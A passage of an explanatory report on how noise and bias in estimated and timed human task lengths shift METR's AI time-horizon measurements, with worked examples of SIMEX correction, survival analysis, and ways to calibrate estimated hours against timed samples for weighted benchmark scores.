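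Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's analysis, recalls hearing that only 60% of estimates were within a factor of 3 of the average timed result, whereas a σ of 1.05 would put about 70% there. Either figure could overstate the accuracy of the estimates that matter most, because METR can only check an estimate when somebody has finished the task, and tasks that nobody has finished may be harder to estimate.

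### Errors that run in one direction

Suppose the recorded length of a task is *c* × *t*^*g*, where *t* is its true length. The factor *c* is a uniform bias, and the exponent *g* is a size effect like the one in the previous section's compressed estimates. Putting this into METR's formula changes the 50% horizon from *h* to *c* × *h*^*g*.

The uniform bias multiplies every agent's horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't change the doubling time (how long the horizon of the best agents takes to double). The size effect does change it, because the measured doubling time is the true one divided by *g*. If the true doubling time is four months and the lengths are compressed with *g* = 0.8, the measured one will be five months. If the lengths are stretched instead, progress will look faster than it is.

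This may have happened when METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified. The horizon on those issues doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. METR suggests that the annotators underestimated how long contractors need for the easier issues, which fits the timings in the previous section. An agent whose horizon grows from the shortest range to the one-to-four-hour range has doubled it almost five times on the assigned lengths, but twice on the timed lengths. Scaling the 70 days by that ratio gives about 170 days, which would more than account for the difference, although this estimate rests on only six timed issues.

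### How noise flattens the curve

Noise can still change the horizon when it is equally likely to make a length too long or too short. In an invented suite, for example, the true lengths center on 1 hour, with about two-thirds of the tasks between 13 minutes and 4.5 hours, and the recorded lengths are typically off by a factor of 2 in either direction. The agent has a true 50% horizon of 8 hours and β = 1.

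Because of regression to the mean, tasks recorded as 16 hours long typically have a true length of 9.8 hours, while the shortest recorded lengths tend to be too low. The results below are approximate.

| Recorded length | Typical true length | Success on tasks that really take the recorded time | Success on tasks with this recorded length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 19 min | 97% | 95% |
| 1 h | 1 h | 89% | 87% |
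| 4 h | 3.1 h | 67% | 71% |
| 16 h | 9.8 h | 33% | 45% |

The agent seems a little worse than it really is on short tasks and much better than it really is on long ones, so the fitted curve is too flat. It falls to 50% success at about 12.5 hours instead of 8.

The effect on other agents depends on where their horizons lie in the suite.

| True 50% horizon | Measured 50% horizon | True 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
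|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 11 min | 3.8 min | 1.8 min |
| 1 h | 1 h | 15 min | 10 min |
| 8 h | 12.5 h | 2 h | 2 h |

The noise flattens the curve around the middle of the suite's task lengths. An agent whose 50% horizon lies there keeps that horizon, but its 80% horizon falls by a third, because a flatter curve reaches 80% only at much shorter tasks. For the strongest agent, the whole curve also rises, which happens to offset the flattening at 80%, so its 80% horizon stays about the same.

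Task lengths in METR's real suite are spread more evenly, from 1 second to 30 hours. Away from the ends, overestimated and underestimated lengths roughly balance, so the 50% horizon of an agent in the middle or lower part of the range should change little. METR's adjustment for noise, described below, barely changed the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, though it consistently raised the 80% horizons.

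Nothing balances the overestimates near the top of the range. The suite also contains no task over 30 hours, and METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6 still predicts a success rate of about 37% at that length. The suite therefore lacks tasks long enough for the agent to fail nearly all of them, which would constrain the upper part of the curve.

Failures on very short tasks also flatten the logistic curve, because it predicts near-certain success on them. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the agent manages 90%, a gentler slope reduces the penalty for the mismatch, but it also moves the 50% horizon. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better record, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

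METR also made the problem worse by mistake. Until March 2026, its fitting procedure penalized large values of β, which flattened every curve slightly. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### Estimating the noise-free horizon

Removing the noise from the recorded lengths would require timing the tasks again. *SIMEX* ("simulate and extrapolate") is a statistical method that adds more noise, measures the effect, and extends the pattern back to zero noise. METR applied it as follows.

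1. It assumed noise with a σ of 0.78/√*n* for a task with *n* successful timed attempts and 1.05 for an estimated task. It assumed none for the 66 shortest tasks, which it had timed in a different way and which hardly affect the result.
2. It multiplied the recorded lengths by random factors of that kind. The amount of added noise is λ, so λ = 1 means adding as much noise variance as the data are thought to contain already.
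3. At each value of λ it made 200 noisy datasets and fitted the horizon to each.
4. It fitted a curve in which the horizon is multiplied by exp(*b*λ), then set λ = −1 to estimate the horizon with no noise.

For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose by 9% to 76 minutes. These changes imply a β of about 0.77 instead of 0.59, so the adjusted curve is steeper.

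The figure of 7.6 hours is very uncertain. It implies that adding the same amount of noise again raises the horizon by about 57% on average, but METR found that results for individual datasets ranged from no change to a 150% increase. The noise already in the data is a single random draw, and its effect on the horizon is unknown. For frontier models, METR says it can't rule out a reduction of 0% to 60%, which would put the horizon for Opus 4.6 between about 5 and 12 hours.

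The extrapolation also depends on the shape of the curve in step 4. If each increment of noise added a fixed number of hours instead of a fixed percentage, the same 57% increase would extrapolate back to about 5 hours.

METR repeated the exercise with other methods of fitting the success curve. The unadjusted figures in the last three rows below are calculated from the percentage changes METR reports.

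| Curve | 50% horizon before | After removing noise | After removing noise, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 h | 7.6 h | 5.3 h |
| Same, with success limited to 99.5% | 11.2 h | 7.1 h | 5.2 h |
| Logistic with one β for all agents | 8.4 h | 7.9 h | 5.6 h |
| Weibull curve, from survival analysis | 11.2 h | 6.8 h | 5.2 h |

The choice of curve moves Opus 4.6's horizon by several hours before the adjustment, but the four methods agree to within about an hour after it. The curve with one β for all agents hardly changes, probably because a single agent's results can no longer flatten it. It also predicted results on unseen task families better than any other curve METR tried, and Nguyen and Fithian found the same advantage in their own tests. Its better predictions are a good reason to prefer an estimate of about 8 hours to 12 for Opus 4.6, even without trusting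 SIMEX.

The last column leaves out the roughly 15% of tasks whose instructions or solutions are public. This lowers the horizon mostly because it removes five machine learning research tasks, drawn from RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. Evidently, a handful of tasks can move the horizon about as much as all the noise in the task lengths.

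METR also ran a much simpler test, cutting every recorded length above 8 hours down to 8. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15% and hardly changed older models' horizons or 80% horizons. METR chose 8 hours because it thinks several tasks really are at least that long. Some horizons still stayed above 8 hours, and METR takes this as a sign that they aren't caused by a few wildly overestimated tasks. But no task is longer than 8 hours after the cap, so any horizon above that comes from extending the curve past the data.

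The cap also misses many of the errors that SIMEX is meant to correct. For example, a task that takes 2 hours but is recorded as taking 6 stays at 6.

### The argument over untimed tasks

In METR's original paper, adding independent noise to the timed task lengths had minimal impact on the results, according to Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026. This is compatible with the later analysis because the best agent in the paper, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes, well short of the longest tasks, and the paper's main claim was about the doubling time.

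Kwa adds that even errors that vary with task length would not change the doubling time much, because the suite's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. The paper's figures support this for the long-run trend. The horizon doubled nearly 12 times between GPT-2, at 2 seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes. Overestimating the longest tasks by a factor of 2 would add one false doubling, an error of about 9%, which is smaller than the paper's uncertainty of about 19%.

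Tom Cunningham's worry about the untimed long tasks, from the previous section, concerns the 2025 speedup, which covers a much shorter stretch of the chart. The horizon doubled only 1.4 times between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes. If the estimates were right for tasks around 2 hours but too high by a factor of 2 for those around 5 hours, the true figure would be 0.4 doublings, and if the 5-hour estimates were too low by the same factor, it would be 2.4. Kwa's answer about the long range of task lengths doesn't help here, and he concedes the point.

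*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticizes METR's time estimates for a task the contributor wrote for HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's suite. Nobody completed the task in METR's timed runs, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited. Both the contributor and the tester earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor trusts the tester but not this arrangement, and also points out that METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

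The contributor then reran METR's analysis without the estimated tasks and, to their surprise, got almost the same trend. One possible reason is that METR had adjusted the estimates well. Another is that most of the estimated tasks were so hard that no agent passed them, so it made little difference whether their length was 10 hours or 20. The contributor warned that the lengths might matter more for the next year's agents, as they do for an agent like Opus 4.6, which passed some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

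METR's researchers replied that they were most confident in the roughly exponential growth of horizons on their tasks, less confident in the exact doubling time, and least confident in any one agent's horizon. They also said they would have liked timed completions for every task, but had already spent more than $150,000 on timing.

Timing people on longer tasks costs more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two timed completions for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would need more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer in its suite from 14 to 31. This narrowed the confidence intervals for the strongest agents, but the intervals don't reflect whether anyone timed the new tasks.

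### Failed attempts

Even when METR times people on a task, it discards the failed attempts. In the 2025 paper, people made 558 timed attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286. The task contributor objects that discarding the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Contractors could give up on a task when they were making no progress, and METR mostly stopped them at eight hours, so a task's recorded length comes from the people who were quick enough to finish.

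Suppose four engineers would need 3, 5, 7 and 20 hours for a task, but the last one stops after 8. The geometric mean of the three successful times is 4.7 hours, while the geometric mean of all four times would be 6.8. The evaluator knows only that the fourth time is more than 8 hours. Counting it as exactly 8 raises the mean to 5.4. *Survival analysis*, a set of methods developed for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end, can use this partial information and would raise the mean further.

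Kwa agrees that survival analysis would increase the measured lengths, but he defends discarding the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Someone who misreads an instruction and submits a wrong answer after an hour gives little evidence that the task takes longer than an hour, while someone who works steadily for eight hours and runs out of time gives much better evidence that it takes longer than eight. The right treatment therefore probably lies between METR's and a survival analysis that counts every failure.

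*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), an independent reanalysis, estimated that taking failed attempts into account raised agents' horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas the correction for noise lowers them. If that range applied to Opus 4.6 and the two corrections could be multiplied, METR's adjusted 7.6 hours would rise to between 9.8 and 11.2. The corrections probably can't be multiplied, because a model that includes failures would also change the estimate of the noise, but the published 12 hours may be closer to right than the SIMEX result alone suggests.

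### Other conventions for human time

Kwa estimates that other reasonable conventions for human time could change time horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Using the arithmetic mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%, because a few slow runs pull up the arithmetic mean, as they pull mean hours above the median.

Hiring faster people would lower the task lengths. METR's contractors are skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, and Kwa expects top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, to be faster.

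Familiarity with the code makes a much larger difference. On a small set of METR's own pull requests, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the repositories. The agents' success rates matched what METR would predict from the contractors' times but were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore describes a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in 2 hours. If the same ratio held for longer work, a horizon of 12 contractor hours would equal 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time. A company's own ticket estimates usually assume someone who knows the codebase, so comparing them with METR's horizons could easily introduce a larger error than all the noise in METR's task lengths.

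### Tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty

Even if every task length were correct, agents' success would vary a lot among tasks of similar length, because human time is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for an agent. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Some of this variation may come from errors in the recorded lengths, but much of it probably reflects real differences in difficulty for agents.

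Such differences have led to a disagreement about the 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes the data with a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty, and argues that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. The argument depends on what "80%" refers to. Suppose an agent passes three one-hour tasks 100%, 90% and 20% of the time. It succeeds 90% of the time on the median task but 70% of the time on average, so its 80% horizon is longer than an hour under the first definition and shorter under the second. The reanalysis takes METR's figures to describe the typical task. Barry thinks METR's usual method comes close to the average over all tasks, since it fits the curve directly to the raw success rates, and in that case the criticism would be much weaker.

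Barry also points out that if a statistical model allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, it will treat errors in the lengths as real differences in difficulty. The extra scatter lowers the 80% horizon, although part of it only reflects poor estimates. An evaluator who wants the horizon for tasks with accurate lengths has to separate estimation errors from real differences in difficulty, which requires some tasks with both an estimate and a timed completion.

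In a reanalysis published in October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian also give each task its own difficulty. They find that difficulty for agents rises steadily with human time over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. They conclude that raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the flat stretch, a small change in an agent's success rate shifts its horizon a lot, whether that change comes from a better agent or from errors in the lengths of a few tasks.

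### The measure since March 2026

When METR published its SIMEX results, it said it hoped to use simulations and Bayesian models that account for length noise directly. ErnestScribbler has since published the most direct treatment, which replaces each task's single length with a range and carries that uncertainty through to the horizons. The range reflects how many people finished the task, how many failed, and whether the length was only an estimate. This made the confidence intervals 14% wider. The increase was small because the intervals were already very wide, mainly due to which tasks happen to be in the suite.

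The reanalysis also tested what would happen if all the task lengths were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another. Horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Individual horizons had become hard to interpret even without these errors. The published 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated, meaning the best agents pass most of its tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

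METR released a new round of measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One appendix covers estimating difficulty and timing people, and another covers diagnostics for the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. The longer tasks make it possible again to place a limit on the time horizons of the strongest agents. But if the new lengths are mostly estimates, as that description suggests, the longest time horizons on the chart will depend even more on figures that nobody has checked by timing people.

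ErnestScribbler names one bias that could still change the doubling time. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, who would finish them faster than the engineers who timed the easier tasks would have. The estimated lengths of the long tasks would then be too short relative to the rest, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. Testing this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

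## Calibrating estimated hours against timed work

Evaluators who can't time people on every task in a suite can still improve its estimated hours by averaging several people's estimates, timing a random sample of tasks, and using the measured times to correct the other estimates. Some error will remain, so readers also need enough detail to see how much a score depends on its weights.

### Averaging estimators

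Averaging several estimates of the same item reduces only the errors that the estimators don't share. Suppose each person's error has a standard deviation of σ on a log scale, and the errors of any two people on the same item correlate at ρ. If *k* people estimate the item, the average of their logarithms has a variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / *k*)

The second term shrinks as more people give estimates, but σ²ρ stays the same. The table starts from the σ of 1.05 that METR found for its researchers' estimates.

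| Estimators per item | Remaining σ if ρ = 0.3 | Remaining σ if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited | 0.58 | 0.81 |

At ρ = 0.3, using three estimators reduces the typical error from a factor of 2.9 to 2.2. By the first-order formula, this reduces the scatter in the weighted pass rate from 4.8 points to 3.0 in the 200-item version of the running example.

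Both values of ρ are assumptions, and evaluators can't check them by looking at how much their estimators disagree. Disagreement measures only σ²(1 − ρ), the part of the error that people don't share. If METR's researchers disagreed about as much as Grimstad and Jørgensen's consultants, whose estimates of one task had a standard deviation of 0.66, ρ would be about 0.6, and ten estimators would do little better than three. (For a pass rate, only shared errors about particular items matter.)

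Studies have found that combining estimates improves accuracy modestly. *Combination of Software Development Effort Prediction Intervals*, by Jørgensen and Moløkken, cites a review of 30 forecasting studies in which the average of several forecasts was 12.5% more accurate than one forecast picked at random. In his review of expert estimation, Jørgensen concludes that three to five people with different backgrounds usually provide most of the benefit, which fits the way the table levels off.

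In Jørgensen and Moløkken's group-estimation experiment, described earlier, the project took about 2,400 hours, and all 20 individual estimates were lower. They averaged 1,088 hours, or 45% of the actual figure. Because the estimators all erred in the same direction, adding more people from the same company would not have helped. The five groups averaged 1,548 hours. The software developers, who presumably knew most about how to build the system, gave the lowest individual estimates, averaging 665 hours, while the managers responsible for customers and contracts averaged 1,487. One project is not enough to tell whether these people underestimate all projects or just misjudged this one.

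Picking the best estimator instead of averaging estimates works only moderately well. Jørgensen's 2007 review reports that among 20 experienced professionals, accuracy on earlier tasks correlated at 0.40 with accuracy on later ones. Past errors correctly identified the more optimistic of two people 68% of the time.

Combining people with a different kind of estimator may help more, because they are less likely to make the same errors. Of the four studies in Jørgensen's review that mixed expert judgment with formal models, one found that a simple average of an expert's estimate and two models' estimates beat the best single method. An evaluator could average an engineer's estimate with a language model's. In Anthropic's JIRA test, the log-scale correlations were 0.67 for the developers and 0.46 for Claude. The best weighted combination would reach about 0.72 if their errors were independent,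 but would barely improve on the developers alone if their estimates correlated at 0.6.

### Reference classes

Reference-class forecasting grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy. To correct for that fallacy, it bases estimates on records of similar jobs instead of a mental picture of the new one. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) gives three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of the relevant quantity in that class, and compares the new project with the distribution. The method assumes that the new project will go no better and no worse than the old ones.

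The ratio of recorded to estimated hours for each type of work is useful for calibrating a task suite. In the 200-hour suite of feature work, debugging and research code, halving the debugging hours lowered the agent's score from 53% to 48%. If the team's past debugging tickets took twice their estimates, doubling the halved debugging estimates brings the score back to 53%.

Most of the evidence on reference class forecasting comes from whole projects, and it is mixed. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with the most common traditional ones on data from real projects and found that it forecast both cost and time best. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, a case study of an Australian road authority, is more cautious. It notes that forecasters struggle to collect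 enough similar projects with accurate costs, and that few studies have compared the method's accuracy with that of its main rivals. Narrowing the class makes its projects more similar but leaves fewer of them. A software company may have thousands of old tickets, so its problem is more often the quality of the recorded hours.

Estimators who see past results still tend to guess too low. In an experiment reported in *Can the outside-view approach improve planning decisions in software development projects?* (Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink, 2016), showing some participants how long earlier work had taken before they estimated the features of a new system reduced their underestimation but did not remove it. *A project effort estimation study* (Ohlsson, Wohlin and Regnell) found average errors of 14% to 19% whatever approach people used. The best estimates came from people who combined past data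 with their own judgment.

People are good at finding similar past tasks but poor at adjusting for the differences, according to Jørgensen's review of expert estimation. In one study he cites, the most accurate method had people choose the similar tasks and a simple formula adjust for the differences. An evaluator could have engineers match each ticket to a few old ones, then calculate its hours from the hours recorded for those.

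A reference class corrects every ticket of a given type by the same factor, so it leaves the errors from hidden difficulty untouched.

### Timing a sample

Timing some of the items gives the evaluator a direct measure of how the estimates relate to real hours. If *e* is the estimated hours and *t* the timed hours, the evaluator fits a straight line to their logarithms,

log *t* = *a* + *b* × log *e*

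and uses it to convert the estimates of the untimed items. In the running example, where compressed estimates of 1.5, 4 and 10 hours raised the score from 39% to 52%, a line through the shortest and longest items has a slope *b* of 1.58 and turns the three estimates into 1, 4.7 and 20 hours. The score returns to 41%. It doesn't reach 39% because the errors don't lie exactly on a line, so the middle items come out slightly too long.

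A slope above 1 spreads out estimates that are too close together, and a slope below 1, such as the 0.87 Jones found at SiP, moves estimates that are too far apart closer together. The constant *a* affects a time horizon but not a pass rate. The line has to predict timed hours from estimates, not the reverse, because untimed items have only estimates.

The evaluator should choose items at random within bands of estimated size, because engineers who choose their own will probably pick tickets that look clear and quick. Without bands, a random sample of 30 items from the 200-item version of the example would include only about three of the 20-hour items, which together carry nearly half the suite's weight. Timing ten items of each size would take about 250 hours, compared with about 120 for the plain random sample and 820 for the whole suite.

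The people doing the timed work should not see the estimates. In his InfoQ article, Jørgensen warns that estimates can influence the work. Work expands to fill the time when an estimate is too high, and quality may suffer when it is too low. Both effects would pull the timed hours toward the estimates and make the estimates look more accurate than they are.

### How many items to time

Thirty timed items give a surprisingly imprecise slope. If *s* is the spread of the timed hours around the line, *d* is the spread of the estimates (both as standard deviations on a log scale) and *n* is the number of timed items, the standard error of the slope is about

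*s* / (*d* × √*n*)

With *s* = 1.05, *d* = 1.2 and *n* = 30, the standard error of the slope is 0.16. If the estimates in the running example were already right, the true slope would be 1. A sample slope that was off by one standard error would then move the score from 39% to about 34% or 44%, and a slope that was off by two would move it to about 30% or 50%. The correction could therefore distort the score as much as the compression it is meant to correct.

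A slope of 1.58 with a standard error of 0.16 is clear evidence of compression that is worth correcting, but a slope of 1.1 with the same standard error is compatible with no compression. Halving the standard error would take 120 items, four times as many.

An evaluator can gain precision without adding timed runs. Averaging several people's estimates for each item should bring the timed hours closer to the fitted line, and reducing the spread around that line from 1.05 to 0.8 would cut the standard error to 0.12. Even with the spread at 1.05, taking all 30 items from the shortest and longest fifths of the suite would cut the standard error to about 0.11 if the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve. That is as precise as timing 65 items drawn from the whole suite. But the evaluator would have no items in the middle to show whether the relationship is a straight line, and the long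 items are expensive to time. Timing more items once each is also better than timing fewer items twice, because a second run reduces the noise in the timing but not the error in the estimate.

Timed items can also reveal differences in difficulty among items with the same estimate, which a line fitted to the estimates cannot correct. In the earlier example, where the 4-hour items were a mixture of 2-hour and 6-hour ones, the items the agent completed had taken people 0.90 times the estimated hours in total, and the items it failed had taken 1.06 times. Applying these two ratios separately changes the agent's share of hours completed from 39% to the correct 35%. With 30 timed items the ratios would be very rough, and each agent needs its own pair.

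### From median to mean hours

A line fitted to the logarithms of the hours predicts the median time for items with a given estimate, but weights should be means. If the timed hours are normally distributed around the line on the log scale, multiplying the median by the factor given earlier, exp(*s*²/2), gives the mean. This factor is about 1.7 at *s* = 1.05.

An evaluator who uses measured hours for timed items and predicted medians for the rest has to apply this factor even if *s* is the same at every size. Otherwise, the untimed items would get too little weight.

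Evaluators who don't want to assume a bell curve can divide each timed item's hours by its predicted hours and use the average ratio as the correction. In a small sample, one run that went badly wrong can dominate this average. With 30 items and a spread of 1.05, its standard error is about 26%.

METR's geometric mean times for successful runs are close to medians. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* justifies them by arguing that they predict a model's success better than ordinary means do. That justification suits a time horizon but not a weighted pass rate.

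### Items too long to time

The items with the most weight are often too expensive to time. An estimator can give a range for these instead of a single figure. But when Jørgensen and Moløkken asked 20 professionals for ranges with a 90% chance of containing the actual hours, only 2 of the ranges contained them.

Jørgensen suggests a different procedure, in which the estimator gives the most likely hours, the evaluator sets a range from half to twice that figure, and the estimator judges how likely the actual hours are to fall inside it. On a set of maintenance tasks, this made people's stated confidence match the results significantly better. The evaluator can also use the stated probability to calculate the mean hours, which can serve as the task's weight. For example, if the estimate is 20 hours, the range is 10 to 40. Assuming the times are lognormal with a median of 20, 90% confidence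 in that range implies a mean of 22 hours, and 60% confidence implies a mean of 28.

A 40-hour item can also be split into ten parts of about 4 hours, which people can time. If each part's log hours have a standard deviation of 0.78, METR's figure for a single timed run, the hours for one part are uncertain by 91%. The total is uncertain by about 29% if the errors are independent. If the errors correlate at 0.5, perhaps because the same unfamiliar system slows down every part, the total is uncertain by 68%, which is not much better than for a single part.

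Splitting a task into parts also introduces errors. The list of parts may leave out the work of joining them, and whoever wrote the list has already done some of the design. If a different newcomer takes each part, the total includes the time to learn the codebase once for each part. In experiments with small office tasks, separate estimates added up to more than a single estimate for all the tasks, which improves accuracy when people guess too low and reduces it when they guess too high. Jørgensen's review cites one study in which splitting improved software estimates in only one of two experiments, and another in which people who estimated part by part were more optimistic. He recommends estimating the whole and the parts independently and looking into any large difference.

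Timed runs that end without a solution can serve as lower bounds, as in the survival analysis described earlier. A *censored regression* fits the same line as before, but for an unfinished run it uses the probability that the time exceeds the limit instead of an exact time. With a spread of 1.05, about a quarter of runs on items with a predicted median of 4 hours would last longer than 8 hours, and those runs would have a median of about 13 hours. For items with a predicted median of 20 hours, about 80% of runs would pass the limit, and their median would be about 26 hours. Reaching the eight-hour limit therefore raises the expected time proportionally more for an item predicted to be short than for one predicted to be long.

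Only runs that ended because time ran out should count as lower bounds on how long a task takes. METR points out that ignoring other failures is most misleading when the cause would also make a model fail, for example when a task requires a guess.

Another option is to infer human hours from AI models' results. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability from right and wrong answers. They treat models as the students and tasks as the questions. They then fit a line between a task's difficulty and the logarithm of its human time on METR's 170 tasks. The line explains 81% of the variance, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.3 times as many hours. They use the line to predict hours for tasks in other benchmarks without timing anyone.

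The fit would be less accurate for weighting tickets than it sounds. METR's tasks run from 1 second to 30 hours, and if they were evenly spread over that range on a log scale, the unexplained 19% would mean that estimates were typically off by a factor of about 4. The method also works poorly on the hardest items, and the researchers left out the cybersecurity tasks that no model had solved because their difficulty estimates would be unreliable.

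Weights from this method also depend on the agents' results. A task that is quick for people but hard for models gets too many hours, so failing it lowers an agent's score too much. In METR's experiment with the folder of research papers, people took longer on the version with randomized names, but o1 succeeded on it more often, so hours inferred from o1's results would have wrongly rated it the shorter task.

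### Reporting the score

An evaluator can publish enough detail for readers to apply their own weights. The most useful figures are the number of items, the hours per item and the agent's success rate in each size band, along with how many of the items someone timed. Readers who think the long items take 30 hours instead of 20 can then recalculate the score. The table shows how the score in the running example depends on the weights.

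| Weights | Hours for short, medium and long items | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every item equal | 1, 1, 1 | 70% |
| Estimates before calibration | 1.5, 4, 10 | 52% |
| Calibrated estimates | 1, 4.7, 20 | 41% |
| Calibrated, long items take half as long | 1, 4.7, 10 | 50% |
| Calibrated, long items take twice as long | 1, 4.7, 40 | 31% |

The unweighted rate needs no estimates, so it is worth reporting beside the weighted one. A large gap between them means the agent does much worse on long items, and errors in the estimated hours for those items will noticeably change the weighted rate. In this example, a fair summary would be "41%, or 31% to 50% if the estimates for the two long items are off by a factor of two."

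For a larger suite, the evaluator can simulate the uncertainty by drawing a slope from its estimated range, adding a random error to each untimed item's hours, recalculating the score, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 90% of the results gives a range for the score. When comparing two agents, the evaluator should use the same simulated hours for both and report how often each one scores higher. The simulated errors are independent of the agent's results, so the range will be too narrow if hidden difficulty is common. Evaluators should also finalize the calibration before they see any agent's score, since they could otherwise choose among several defensible sets of weights based on how they rank the agents.

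Nguyen and Fithian similarly recommend interpreting time horizons together with diagnostic plots of how task difficulty for AI rises with human time. A timed sample is useful here too, because it measures the noise in the estimates, which METR's SIMEX correction otherwise has to assume.

### Broad bands or exact hours

Asking estimators for a band such as "1 to 4 hours" loses less information than it seems to. If items are evenly spread within each band on a log scale and the evaluator assigns each item the middle value of its band, rounding adds the following error to the estimates.

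| Width of each band | Added σ | Total σ from 1.05 | Total σ from 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hours | 0 | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| Factor of 2 | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Factor of 4 | 0.40 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| Factor of 10 | 0.66 | 1.24 | 1.02 |

Fourfold bands make a single person's estimates only about 7% noisier. They also take less time to fill in and don't suggest that anyone can tell a 6-hour ticket from a 7-hour one. The increase in noise is larger when several people's estimates have been averaged, so exact figures make more sense there.

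The number of hours the evaluator assigns to each band matters more than the band's width, as METR's timings of the shortest SWE-bench Verified issues showed. Evaluators can avoid guessing this number by timing a few randomly chosen items in every band and using their average. Items in the same band still get the same weight, so the score is slightly too high if the agent fails more of the longer ones. The top band should have an upper limit, and items above that limit need individual estimates because there are few of them and each one can move the score by several points.
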